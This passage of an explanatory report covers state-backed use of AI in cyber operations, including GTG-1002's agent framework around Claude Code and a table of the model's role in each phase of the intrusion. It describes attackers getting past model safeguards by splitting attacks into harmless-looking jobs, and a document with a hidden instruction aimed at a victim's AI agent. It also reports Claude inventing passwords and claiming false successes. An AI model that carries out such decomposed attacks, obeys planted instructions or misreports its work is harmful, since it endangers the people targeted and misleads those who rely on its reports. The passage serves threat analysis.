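# AI in state-backed cyber operations, and what could make them systemic or catastrophic

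## State cyber operations and the meaning of contained, systemic and catastrophic

In a state cyber operation, a government, or a hacking group that serves one, enters a computer network without permission and acts there for the government's benefit. These groups include military and intelligence units, contractors, and criminals whom a government tolerates because they are useful. The term "state-backed actor" covers them all. An intrusion is the entry and everything the attackers do afterwards.

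State-backed actors now use generative AI models at every stage of an intrusion, and since autumn 2025 some have let AI do most of the hands-on work. Nearly all the publicly known damage has stayed inside the organisations they attacked. Judging whether damage will stay contained requires knowing what states want from an intrusion, how one unfolds, and what people mean by "systemic" and "catastrophic", since they use these words in very different ways.

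### What states want from an intrusion

British figures give a rough sense of the scale of state cyber operations. In a June 2026 lecture hosted by RUSI, Richard Horne, head of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May. Around 75% of them, he said, probably had links to states. The title of RUSI's account of the lecture, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, overstates this a little, because the figure covers only incidents the NCSC handled and the share of all attacks is unknown. Reuters (2026) reported that China, Russia and Iran have each denied earlier British accusations.

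States pursue four main aims through intrusions, the most familiar of which is espionage. *NCSC Annual Review launch 2024* (Horne, 2024) cited a large example from autumn 2024, when US authorities reported that actors affiliated with the Chinese state had compromised American telecoms networks.

States use theft to get money or technology. DIGIT reported that the NCSC and its allies have traced a fake IT worker scam to North Korea. In such schemes, people take remote jobs at foreign firms under false identities and send their pay to the regime.

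Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network to be able to disrupt it later. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, the name Western agencies use for a Chinese group inside American infrastructure. Horne told the 2026 audience that adversaries were already doing this and that their footholds could "cause mass disruption in a time of conflict", according to Newswav's *UK infrastructure being targeted by hostile states, GCHQ cyber chief warns*.

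Sabotage means breaking things. The standard example is Stuxnet, malicious software from around 2010 that attacked operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*).

Victims can find it hard to tell these aims apart. Hidden access to a power company's network might be used for spying this year and for sabotage in a war five years from now, and the defender may have no way of knowing its purpose until someone uses it.

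### How an intrusion unfolds

The American defence company Lockheed Martin divided a cyberattack into seven stages, called the Cyber Kill Chain. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) explains the stages and then describes how a hypothetical, fully autonomous AI system would carry out each one if ordered to disrupt a country's election.

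| Stage | What the attacker does | In the imaginary election attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collects information on the target's staff, network and exposed machines | Finds the electoral commission's website and its internet-facing machines |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious code to fit a weakness | Looks for weaknesses in the commission's systems and writes code to use them |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target, for instance by a deceptive email | Writes to staff, or simply logs in with passwords from an older breach |
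| Exploitation | Runs the code and takes control of a first machine | Widens its access and reads the commission's internal documents |
| Installation | Plants software that keeps the access open | Settles on the server and backups that hold the voter registrations |
| Command and control | Opens a hidden channel for instructions | Connects through machines that it hijacked earlier |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the operation was for | Wipes the server and the backups eight days before the vote |

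The eight days come from the stolen documents, which show that the commission prints its polling rolls a week before the election. An attack eight days before the election therefore leaves it without a paper copy. Dubber and Lazar thought AI in 2025 was least able to handle the stage of deciding what to do with access, and when. They judged that specialised AI tools could already complete each of the other six stages independently or nearly so, but they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a system able to run the whole chain without people.

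An attacker generally has to get through every stage, so a moderate improvement at each one can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the seven stages succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which is nearly six times as high. Real stages are not independent, since a team that is good at one is probably good at the next, so the exact multiple means little, but improving every stage still raises the chance of success. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises most current risk models for assuming independence, usually without justification.

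Attackers seldom need unusual methods to get in. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's report on the year to August 2026, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four routes: weaknesses in public-facing applications, deceptive emails (phishing), misuse of valid accounts, and weaknesses in remote-access services.

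### Flaws, exploits, patches and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the designers meant to prevent. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. A patch is the software maker's fix, and it protects only those who install it.

The Log4j affair of 2021 shows how the three fit together. Log4j is an obscure utility inside millions, perhaps billions, of devices and business systems. In November, Chinese researchers disclosed a flaw that could let hackers easily take total control of a machine. According to *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022), volunteers needed two weeks to release a patch, and by then the hacking had begun. Two more patches were needed as more gaps came to light. Many organisations struggled to install any of them because Log4j was buried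 under layers of other software and hard to find.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers begin to use before any fix exists. In 2021, a criminal group used one against Kaseya, a popular tool for managing other companies' computers, and infected between 800 and 1,500 businesses in one attack. But even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws that victims had not patched in time, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a trade association's summary of the NCSC's 2026 review.

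State hackers can use AI as a language model or as an agent. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so a hacker can ask it to translate a stolen document or correct some code. It becomes an AI agent when it can run a program, read the result, choose the next step and continue until the task is done. The software that makes this possible, called the agent framework, gives the model tools and a memory, and often a way to divide work among several agents. In Dubber and Lazar's sketch, an "operations module" makes the plan and assigns jobs to other modules, such as one for research and another for writing code. They thought most of the remaining difficulty lay in making such parts work together reliably.

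"Uplift" is the usual word for what an attacker gains from using AI compared with working without it. Jackson and colleagues list several forms: each step succeeds more often, an attacker can make more attempts in the same time, novices can do what once took training, and complicated operations become easier to coordinate. They also distinguish a model's capabilities, which are sources of risk, from the risk itself. Even when a new model scores very well on a test, harm follows only if someone wants to attack and the target has a weakness they can exploit.

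### Contained and systemic harm

An operation is contained when its harm stays with the targets the attacker chose and those targets can repair their networks, even if they cannot recover stolen secrets. Contained harm can still be very grave. Access to a rival's telecoms networks is about as valuable as anything an intelligence service can hope to get, and the compromise of American networks was a serious blow to national security, but the phones kept working.

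Forscey and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of "systemic", and they attribute much of the disagreement to institutions having different systems in mind. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats the United States as the system and monitors 55 "national critical functions", such as the water supply and elections. The European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees financial stability in the EU, looks for incidents in the financial sector that could seriously hurt the wider economy. Many insurers call a cyber risk systemic when they cannot insure it because too many clients would suffer losses at once.

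Whether an event counts as systemic can depend on who is judging. In 2021 criminals infected Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, and the company shut down fuel pipelines serving the US East Coast. Forscey and colleagues think CISA might count this as systemic, but a financial supervisor might not, because markets stayed stable. An insurer might not either, because most of the losses fell downstream and were probably uninsured.

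Disruption is systemic when harm spreads through shared software, suppliers or services to many organisations that the attacker did not target individually. Forscey and colleagues describe two basic ways this can happen. In a chain reaction, one component fails, those who depend on it can no longer serve their own customers, and the failure spreads outward. In contagion, copies of the same component fail at about the same time, as when one exploit works against every user of a product. Contagion can also set off several chain reactions.

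In August 2025, hackers attacked the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and stopped its assembly lines. The stoppage hurt more than 5,000 other organisations, at a total cost of about £1.9 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, which links the attack to a loose hacking collective and not to a state. The estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades incidents from one to five by their total cost and the number of people affected. It put this one in Category 3 and called it a systemic event. The centre's threshold for grading is fairly low. It considers events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect multiple organisations, according to SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*.

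By this standard, systemic disruption has already happened more than once. Forscey and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2022 that the consequences of every major incident up to then had been "ultimately contained". They were comparing cyber incidents with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and no cyber event had come close to either in scale.

Large espionage campaigns sometimes do not fit neatly into one category. In the SolarWinds case, which came to light in 2020, spies compromised one software supplier and through it reached many of its customers. One risk analytics firm called the breach systemic. However, the spies wanted information and the customers' services kept running, so the case is best read as systemic access without systemic disruption. It is worrying mainly because a different attacker could have used the same access to cause that disruption.

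### Where catastrophe begins

Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous cyber weapons offer a credible path to catastrophe. They follow the American jurist Richard Posner in defining catastrophic risks as "events of low or unknown probability that if they occur inflict enormous losses", often with a large non-monetary part. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but Posner's examples indicate the scale. He put the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end, and pandemics and large asteroid strikes further up. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, uses the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 to show that an event's loss can be enormous whatever its death toll.

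California's legislature did choose numbers. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. People often summarise its threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion, as Jackson and colleagues do. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, also counts serious injuries, but is much narrower in other respects. The harm must be "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and it must come from a single incident. A frontier model, meaning one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must contribute materially to it.

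Under the narrowest part, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". So if a state's hackers closely directed an AI agent through an attack that killed hundreds of people, the cyberattack clause would not apply. Separate clauses cover help with weapons of mass destruction and models that evade control. The law also excludes lawful activity of the US federal government.

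California's $1 billion threshold is low for something called a catastrophe. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* converts the British estimate of that attack's cost to $2.6 billion, and NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Both were very bad for the companies involved, but few people would compare either to the tsunami. It is also unclear whether the carmaker's losses would qualify under the law even if a frontier model had been involved, because the British estimate includes business interruption and the statute refers to property. The law uses the threshold to decide which risks large developers must assess and report. A low figure is sensible for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to whether a disaster would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense.

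Other sources use different thresholds. Chin gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm. Chin also says that people do not typically regard cyber risks as catastrophic, but cites Dubber and Lazar as dissenters. The NCSC's top grade, the "national cyber emergency", requires only serious disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of life, but CPO Magazine reports that none of the 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025 reached it. A forecast of "catastrophic" cyberattacks could therefore mean a bad month for one industry or millions of deaths, and readers learn very little from it unless the forecaster states the threshold.

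### From an intrusion to systemic harm

Some of the conditions for an AI-assisted intrusion to cause systemic harm already exist. States have footholds in infrastructure, and the Jaguar Land Rover attack showed how far damage from a single victim can spread through a supply chain. The evidence on what AI adds is more mixed. According to techUK, none of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks up to its 2026 review had enabled a new class of attack. AI is helping people find flaws much faster than before, but in November *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is only mildly reassuring, since the same article reported Horne's warning that such a rise could come within months.

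Intent also matters. Forscey and colleagues observed in 2022 that most adversaries had not shown a wish to cause systemic harm, but that this could change quickly. A common claim is that whether AI-assisted intrusions cause such harm depends on how effective AI models become and how well people oversee them. Testing that claim requires identifying which links between an intrusion and systemic harm already exist, which are missing, and whether better models or weaker oversight would supply the missing ones.

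## What state programmes are known to do with models in everyday work

Most of the AI use that companies and governments have documented among state-backed hackers resembles ordinary office work. The hackers ask a model to look someone up, translate a message or find a bug in code, then carry on with the intrusion themselves.

The public record starts in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts linked to groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which had mainly wanted help with research, translation and simple coding. Two years later, according to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series on how hackers use AI, models had become "essential tools" for government-backed groups. Google's analysts had still not seen any of these groups gain "breakthrough capabilities". The two findings are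 consistent because a model can save a hacker hours every day without enabling anything that was previously impossible.

### Finding targets and writing to them

In late 2025 APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, used Google's Gemini model to find believable reasons for targets to reply to phishing emails. The hackers used it to look up official email addresses and research possible business partners who could serve as a pretext for making contact. They gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would draw the person into conversation. They also used it to translate text and explain foreign phrases.

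Clumsy grammar used to give many phishing emails away, and Google's analysts think models can largely remove that clue. A model can also keep up a friendly exchange over several messages before the hackers send anything harmful.

The evidence that such research leads to attacks is usually indirect. TEMP.Hex, a Chinese group, used Gemini and other AI tools to collect details about specific people, including some in Pakistan, and about separatist organisations in several countries. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no attack that came directly out of this work, but TEMP.Hex included similar Pakistani targets in a campaign soon afterwards. Google had to infer the connection from what the hackers asked and whom they later attacked.

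APT42 also tried to build an AI tool for searching personal data, according to the November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The "Data Processing Agent" was meant to turn plain-language questions, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled, into database queries. Google did not report that the tool worked. If it did work, it might be more valuable to Iranian intelligence than better phishing emails, because stolen records are of little use until someone sorts through them.

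### Writing and repairing code

UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code, do research and develop tools for intrusions. Gemini refused when the group tried to create things that Google's rules forbid. Hackers can sometimes get around such refusals by presenting a harmful request as study or legitimate security work.

Another Chinese group, APT27, used Gemini to speed up work on an application that probably manages a network of relay devices, which hide where an intruder's traffic comes from. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes this case and a North Korean one in which the gain looks larger. APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google's analysts judged that the resulting arsenal of exploits would be impractical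 to manage without AI. A trained person could do any one of these small tasks, but a small team would struggle to do thousands of them.

By September 2026, one Chinese espionage group was using Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about it and run tests by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google saw only attempts to build the framework and cut off the group's access.

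Hackers who ask a commercial model for help risk exposing their operations to the company that runs it. MuddyWater, an Iranian group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini to help with a script containing the address of its control server and the encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in 2025 that this mistake helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. A more careful group would have removed those details first or used a model on its own machines.

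### Malware that queries a model

In July 2025 Ukrainian government bodies received emails that seemed to come from a ministry official. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned of the emails on 10 July (The Hacker News, 2025) and named the program in the attachment LameHug. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists both names and describes it as the first known malware to build a language model into its attack.

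LameHug carried written descriptions of its tasks instead of the ready-made commands that ordinary malware contains. It sent these descriptions over the internet to a version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it without the developer's supervision, but LameHug used a copy hosted on the platform Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands, which LameHug ran without checking. The program gathered information about the computer, copied documents from common folders and sent everything to a server that the hackers controlled.

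*APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that includes CERT-UA, links the emails to APT28 with "moderate confidence". Russian intelligence controls APT28. Google also attributed the emails to the group, without that qualification. Its analysts said this was the first time they had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

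LameHug was new, but the model probably added little. Copying documents is a basic task, and a competent programmer could have written the commands directly. The model may have made the malware harder to detect, because the file did not contain the harmful commands for antivirus software to recognise. But the hackers depended on an outside service that could cut them off at any time, and Google thinks they were using stolen credentials to access it. The case is better evidence that Russian intelligence will try such methods on real targets in wartime than that the methods work better than older ones.

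Several similar programs have no known link to a state. Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025. It was designed to have Gemini rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but it was still in testing and could not compromise a victim. PROMPTSPY, an Android program, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, then taps or swipes where the model indicates.

Russian-linked hackers have also used AI to prepare malware that runs without a model. They attacked Ukrainian organisations with two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which a model had padded with harmless code to hide the harmful part. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 32 places where LONGSTREAM checked whether the computer was on daylight saving time. CANFAIL still contained comments, apparently written by the model, identifying blocks of code that did nothing.

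### North Korea's remote workers

AI may be most useful to North Korea in its fake IT worker scheme, where the work is mostly writing and talking in foreign languages. On 31 July 2026 the United States and ten allies issued a joint warning, which Japan's Ministry of Finance published as *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The governments said the workers use AI to hide their identities and expand their activities, and that their pay helps fund nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. They advised employers to check profiles for signs of bad machine translation, but acknowledged that language models can produce convincing profiles.

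ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’* describes a North Korean network that the security company Recorded Future calls PurpleDelta. Its members sent as many as 60 job applications a day under at least 22 invented identities, using AI-generated profile photos and specially configured ChatGPT assistants. In interviews they copied transcribed questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, sometimes word for word, and they got some wrong. Recorded Future believes they got into at least ten organisations. Other North Korean operatives used software to change their faces on camera, according to LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, which covers a review by the security company TrendAI.

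A successful applicant receives a company laptop and a valid account, and so can reach internal documents without an exploit or malware. PurpleDelta's workers recorded meetings and took source code. The damage still falls mainly on their employers, but a worker with access to the code of a widely used product could do harm well beyond one company.

It is hard to say how much of the scheme's success comes from AI. LBC mentions an American case in which North Koreans got jobs at more than 100 US companies, but notes that TrendAI's review does not establish that AI helped with each job. Human helpers in other countries do much of the essential work by lending their identities, receiving laptops and sometimes attending interviews. North Korea's foreign ministry dismissed the joint warning as a "stereotyped political accusation" and pointed to America's own cyber forces, according to The Star's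 *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026).

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Individual cases cannot show which uses are most common. The largest published attempt to count them comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, staff summarised what the user had done and matched it to techniques in ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue that includes LameHug. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques, and the median account used 16 of them.

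| What the user sought from the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any method of avoiding detection | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a computer's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Far fewer used Claude to help them move through a network they had already entered, where they must react to what they find. Even the 55.9% who sought help with collecting data had not necessarily broken into anything, because a user who asks for a program that copies files may fall into this group before attacking anyone.

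Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the harm's observed or possible impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also saw more users, including some with modest skills, asking for help with operating inside networks.

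The 54 users who sought help moving between machines had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This difference is partly to be expected, because the score rises with the model's contribution and the potential impact, and help inside a victim's network is likely to raise both. GTG-1002, the Chinese group that had AI agents do most of the work in a 2025 espionage campaign, received the highest possible score. It used only 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, so counting techniques would not have shown what was unusual about it.

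The published figures do not separate state-backed users from criminals, which is their most serious limitation for judging state programmes. The 832 accounts are also not a random sample of malicious users, because Anthropic had to catch them first and Guru and colleagues then chose those with enough detail to classify. A careful intelligence service that split its requests among many accounts might never enter the sample, or might appear in it as several unimpressive users.

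A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If users who sought help moving through networks were three times as likely to be sampled as other malicious users, perhaps because their requests look more suspicious, their true share of malicious Claude users would be about 2%, rather than the 6.5% found in the sample. If they were only a third as likely to be sampled, because they are better at hiding, their true share would be about 17%. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which figure is closer to the truth, and Anthropic may not know either.

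The figures also cannot show how many attacks succeeded, or how well the same users would have done without AI. Guru and colleagues say that their scores do not predict success.

### Programmes outside the usual four countries

Western governments are also adopting AI for cyber operations, but they disclose this mostly in budgets and speeches, which contain few details of actual operations. US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, requested $5 million for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. The command justified the money largely by citing defensive uses, such as spotting malicious activity faster.

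In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, said it was using AI agents in missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that a human remained in the loop for all of this work and that the command would gradually let agents do more on their own. He did not name any target or describe an attack.

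States carry out far more cyber operations than the public hears about. General Joshua Rudd, head of Cyber Command, told a Senate hearing that the United States carried out more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, according to *US cyber, special Operations, central to modern war*, a report on the news site Mangalorean. The total does not show how many were offensive or how many involved AI.

Britain and Israel disclose less. Britain's National Cyber Force, which the Ministry of Defence runs with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has said it conducts operations every day, but it gives few examples. Israel seldom confirms offensive operations. Most researchers believe it built Stuxnet with the United States, but neither government has officially admitted it. In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian communications.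 Such a model would help analysts make sense of what the unit collects, which is a different task from breaking into a network.

Chinese officials accuse the US National Security Agency (NSA) of much the same conduct that US officials attribute to China. In April 2025 police in Harbin accused three named people of carrying out cyberattacks on the city's Asian Winter Games for the NSA. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the country's national time service. Outsiders can rarely check the intelligence behind these accusations or behind many Western ones.

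The Russian security company F6 counted nine pro-state groups that used AI against Russian organisations in 2026, up from isolated cases in 2025, according to *Гибридный заход* (2026), an article in the Russian technology publication CNews. The targets included manufacturers, retailers, government bodies and the military sector. F6 did not say which states the groups serve.

The count of nine is less reliable than it sounds. F6 had not attributed one of the nine to any known group. The published evidence for another, Mythic Likho, is a script whose comments look as though a model wrote them. For a third, PhantomCore, F6 found traces of an open-source AI tool for testing networks on one of the group's machines and inferred that the group uses it in attacks.

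The unattributed case, in which hackers tried to use the victim's own AI, is the most interesting technically. In October 2026 they distributed a Russian-language document with a hidden instruction telling any AI agent on the victim's computer to collect certain kinds of files, so that the hackers could take information about those files.

### Why the public record is lopsided

Most of the detailed evidence comes from American companies, and each sees mainly what people do with its own services. Google can read what an Iranian hacker asks Gemini, but not what the same hacker asks a Chinese model or one running on a private server. Chinese groups have also used relay software that pools accounts from several AI companies, which makes it harder for any one company to tell who is asking for what. An American military operator using a model with official approval is unlikely to appear in a list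 of banned accounts, however aggressive the operation.

These companies also have conflicting commercial interests. A firm that sells security products benefits when the threat looks large. A firm that sells models has reason to emphasise the misuse it catches, and some reason to play down what it missed or failed to prevent. Google and Anthropic sell both models and security tools, so a reader cannot assume that their findings are biased in one particular direction. The individual cases are still credible, particularly LameHug, which the Ukrainian government and Google both examined.

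Much of the other evidence over-represents careless hackers. Analysts recognised AI in CANFAIL and in the Mythic Likho script partly because nobody had removed the comments. The best-resourced intelligence services are the most likely to tidy their code and so remove this sign. The record can therefore establish that states use AI for a particular task, but it cannot be used to rank countries by how much they use it.

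Bans can also make misuse appear to end when it has only moved to another service. TrendAI described a hacker who used an American model to steal passwords and work through a victim's network. When the service stopped working reliably, the hacker switched to a Chinese one and continued. The American company would have seen in its own logs only that the requests stopped. LBC reported that TrendAI could not confidently identify who was behind the attack.

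## How AI agents carry out an intrusion under human direction

Two campaigns show how state-backed hackers have used AI agents inside other people's networks. Few of the banned Claude users sought help with this kind of work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese group GTG-1002 using Claude in its spying campaign. A year later, Anthropic described GTG-20006, a Russian operation whose agents rebuilt its malware when security products recognised it. People chose the targets in both campaigns but supervised the agents differently.

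### How GTG-1002 divided the work

GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

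The hackers built an agent framework around Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs itself. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a machine for weaknesses, checking whether a password worked or copying records from a database. It gave each job to a Claude sub-agent, stored the result and used it to choose the next job. Because the framework kept a record of the whole attack, the agents could resume days later without a person having to reconstruct what had happened.

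The division also helped the hackers get past Claude's safeguards, because each small job looked harmless by itself.

The rest of the equipment was mostly ordinary. Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the hackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a free operating system with many security-testing tools. They relied on common open-source programs to scan networks, crack passwords and search databases. The software they wrote themselves mostly connected Claude to these programs, using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other tools.

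### What the agents did and what people approved

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What a person did or approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and listed hundreds of services | Gave general direction, with no approval for each step |
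| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested them and reported the results | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials, and tested which systems they opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of what to take |
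| 6. Keeping records | Documented the attack throughout | Could use the records to resume work or hand it to colleagues |

Anthropic gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it. After a person read the findings and approved the attack, Claude entered the network and began to explore it. Claude's work took one to four hours and the person's took two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

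During the database job, Claude also created a hidden account that would let the hackers back in. In the published timeline, the person gives approval only after this step, so the checkpoints did not cover every important step.

The approvals could be casual. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that people stepped in at a few points with messages like "Yes, continue" or to ask whether Claude was sure, according to a copy of a Verge story on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

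In a shorter account of the campaign, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If this means per target, and each decision took 20 minutes, the decisions would have taken up to 60 hours in total, even if all 30 attacks had reached the last phase. Two people could do that much work in a working week.

But someone who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of work cannot check much of it, and the reviewer was reading findings and recommendations that Claude had written. The approvals therefore let people decide where the attack went next, but gave them much less assurance that the agents' work was correct.

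### Invented passwords and overstated findings

This mattered because Claude was often wrong. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that Claude also reported success when it had failed. His sworn testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

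An early error can waste a lot of later work. If an agent reports a false administrator password, the framework may send other agents to log in with it, and a burst of failed logins can alert the victim. Graham said operators had to spend more time checking the results, which offset some of the time the agents saved. As a hypothetical example, if agents produced 200 findings in an afternoon and each took five minutes to check, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check them all.

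Some errors are much easier to remove than others. A program can check a password by trying it, and can test an exploit by running it on a copy of the target's software. It is harder to check whether a stolen document is valuable, because its value depends on what is already public and what the sponsoring government wants to know.

By 2026 some hackers were building such checks into their frameworks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group whose framework retested its agents' findings to confirm that they gave working access before adding them to a report. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that used agents to look for software flaws, told them to require evidence. False passwords and broken exploits are therefore probably a temporary problem, but mistakes about what information is worth stealing may last longer.

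Errors can also help defenders recognise an AI-assisted campaign. In October 2025 the security company Volexity concluded that another group with suspected Chinese links was using language models. Volexity based this partly on the group's "nonsensical decisions", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

The most widely quoted claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has not described that work consistently. The figure covers tactical operations in its full report, the campaign as a whole in its shorter account, and the campaign's tasks in Graham's written testimony.

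Anthropic's estimate leaves 10 to 20% of the work to people, but that share could be very different depending on whether work is measured by tasks or by time. If the estimate counts tasks, a routine scan counts as much as the decision to break into a ministry. If it measures time, it does not fit the two timed examples very well, because people contributed between about 1% and 14% of the combined working time in those.

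Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Ten people out of eleven is 91%, so this may be the same estimate in another form and should not count as separate evidence.

The share of work that AI did does not measure uplift. Hackers have automated scanning and password testing for decades, and an ordinary script might do most of the tasks in some break-ins if each request counted as a task. Measuring uplift would require comparing GTG-1002 with a similar team using conventional tools, and Anthropic's accounts of the campaign do not include such a comparison.

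Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the campaign looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy. She said existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but thought it was new and frightening for AI to coordinate them largely by itself.

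Mitrokotsa's point is convincing for scanning, but less so for some of the other work. A conventional script follows steps that someone wrote in advance, whereas Claude interpreted results from unfamiliar networks, wrote an exploit for a particular flaw and sorted stolen records by their likely value. Those jobs normally need a person, so automating them probably saved the hackers a lot of skilled labour, though the exact amount is unknown.

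Anthropic's evidence about speed is weaker than it first appeared. The company initially wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but the day after publication it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. After the December hearing, Lee's essay for the security training organisation SANS, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, repeated the withdrawn figure and used it to argue that defenders could not keep up.

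A person at a keyboard can't send several requests per second, but an ordinary scanning program can. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which is a better sign of AI involvement. Anthropic thinks this shows that the model was analysing stolen information, because explaining things to a human reader would have produced much more text.

### What critics doubted and what later evidence settled

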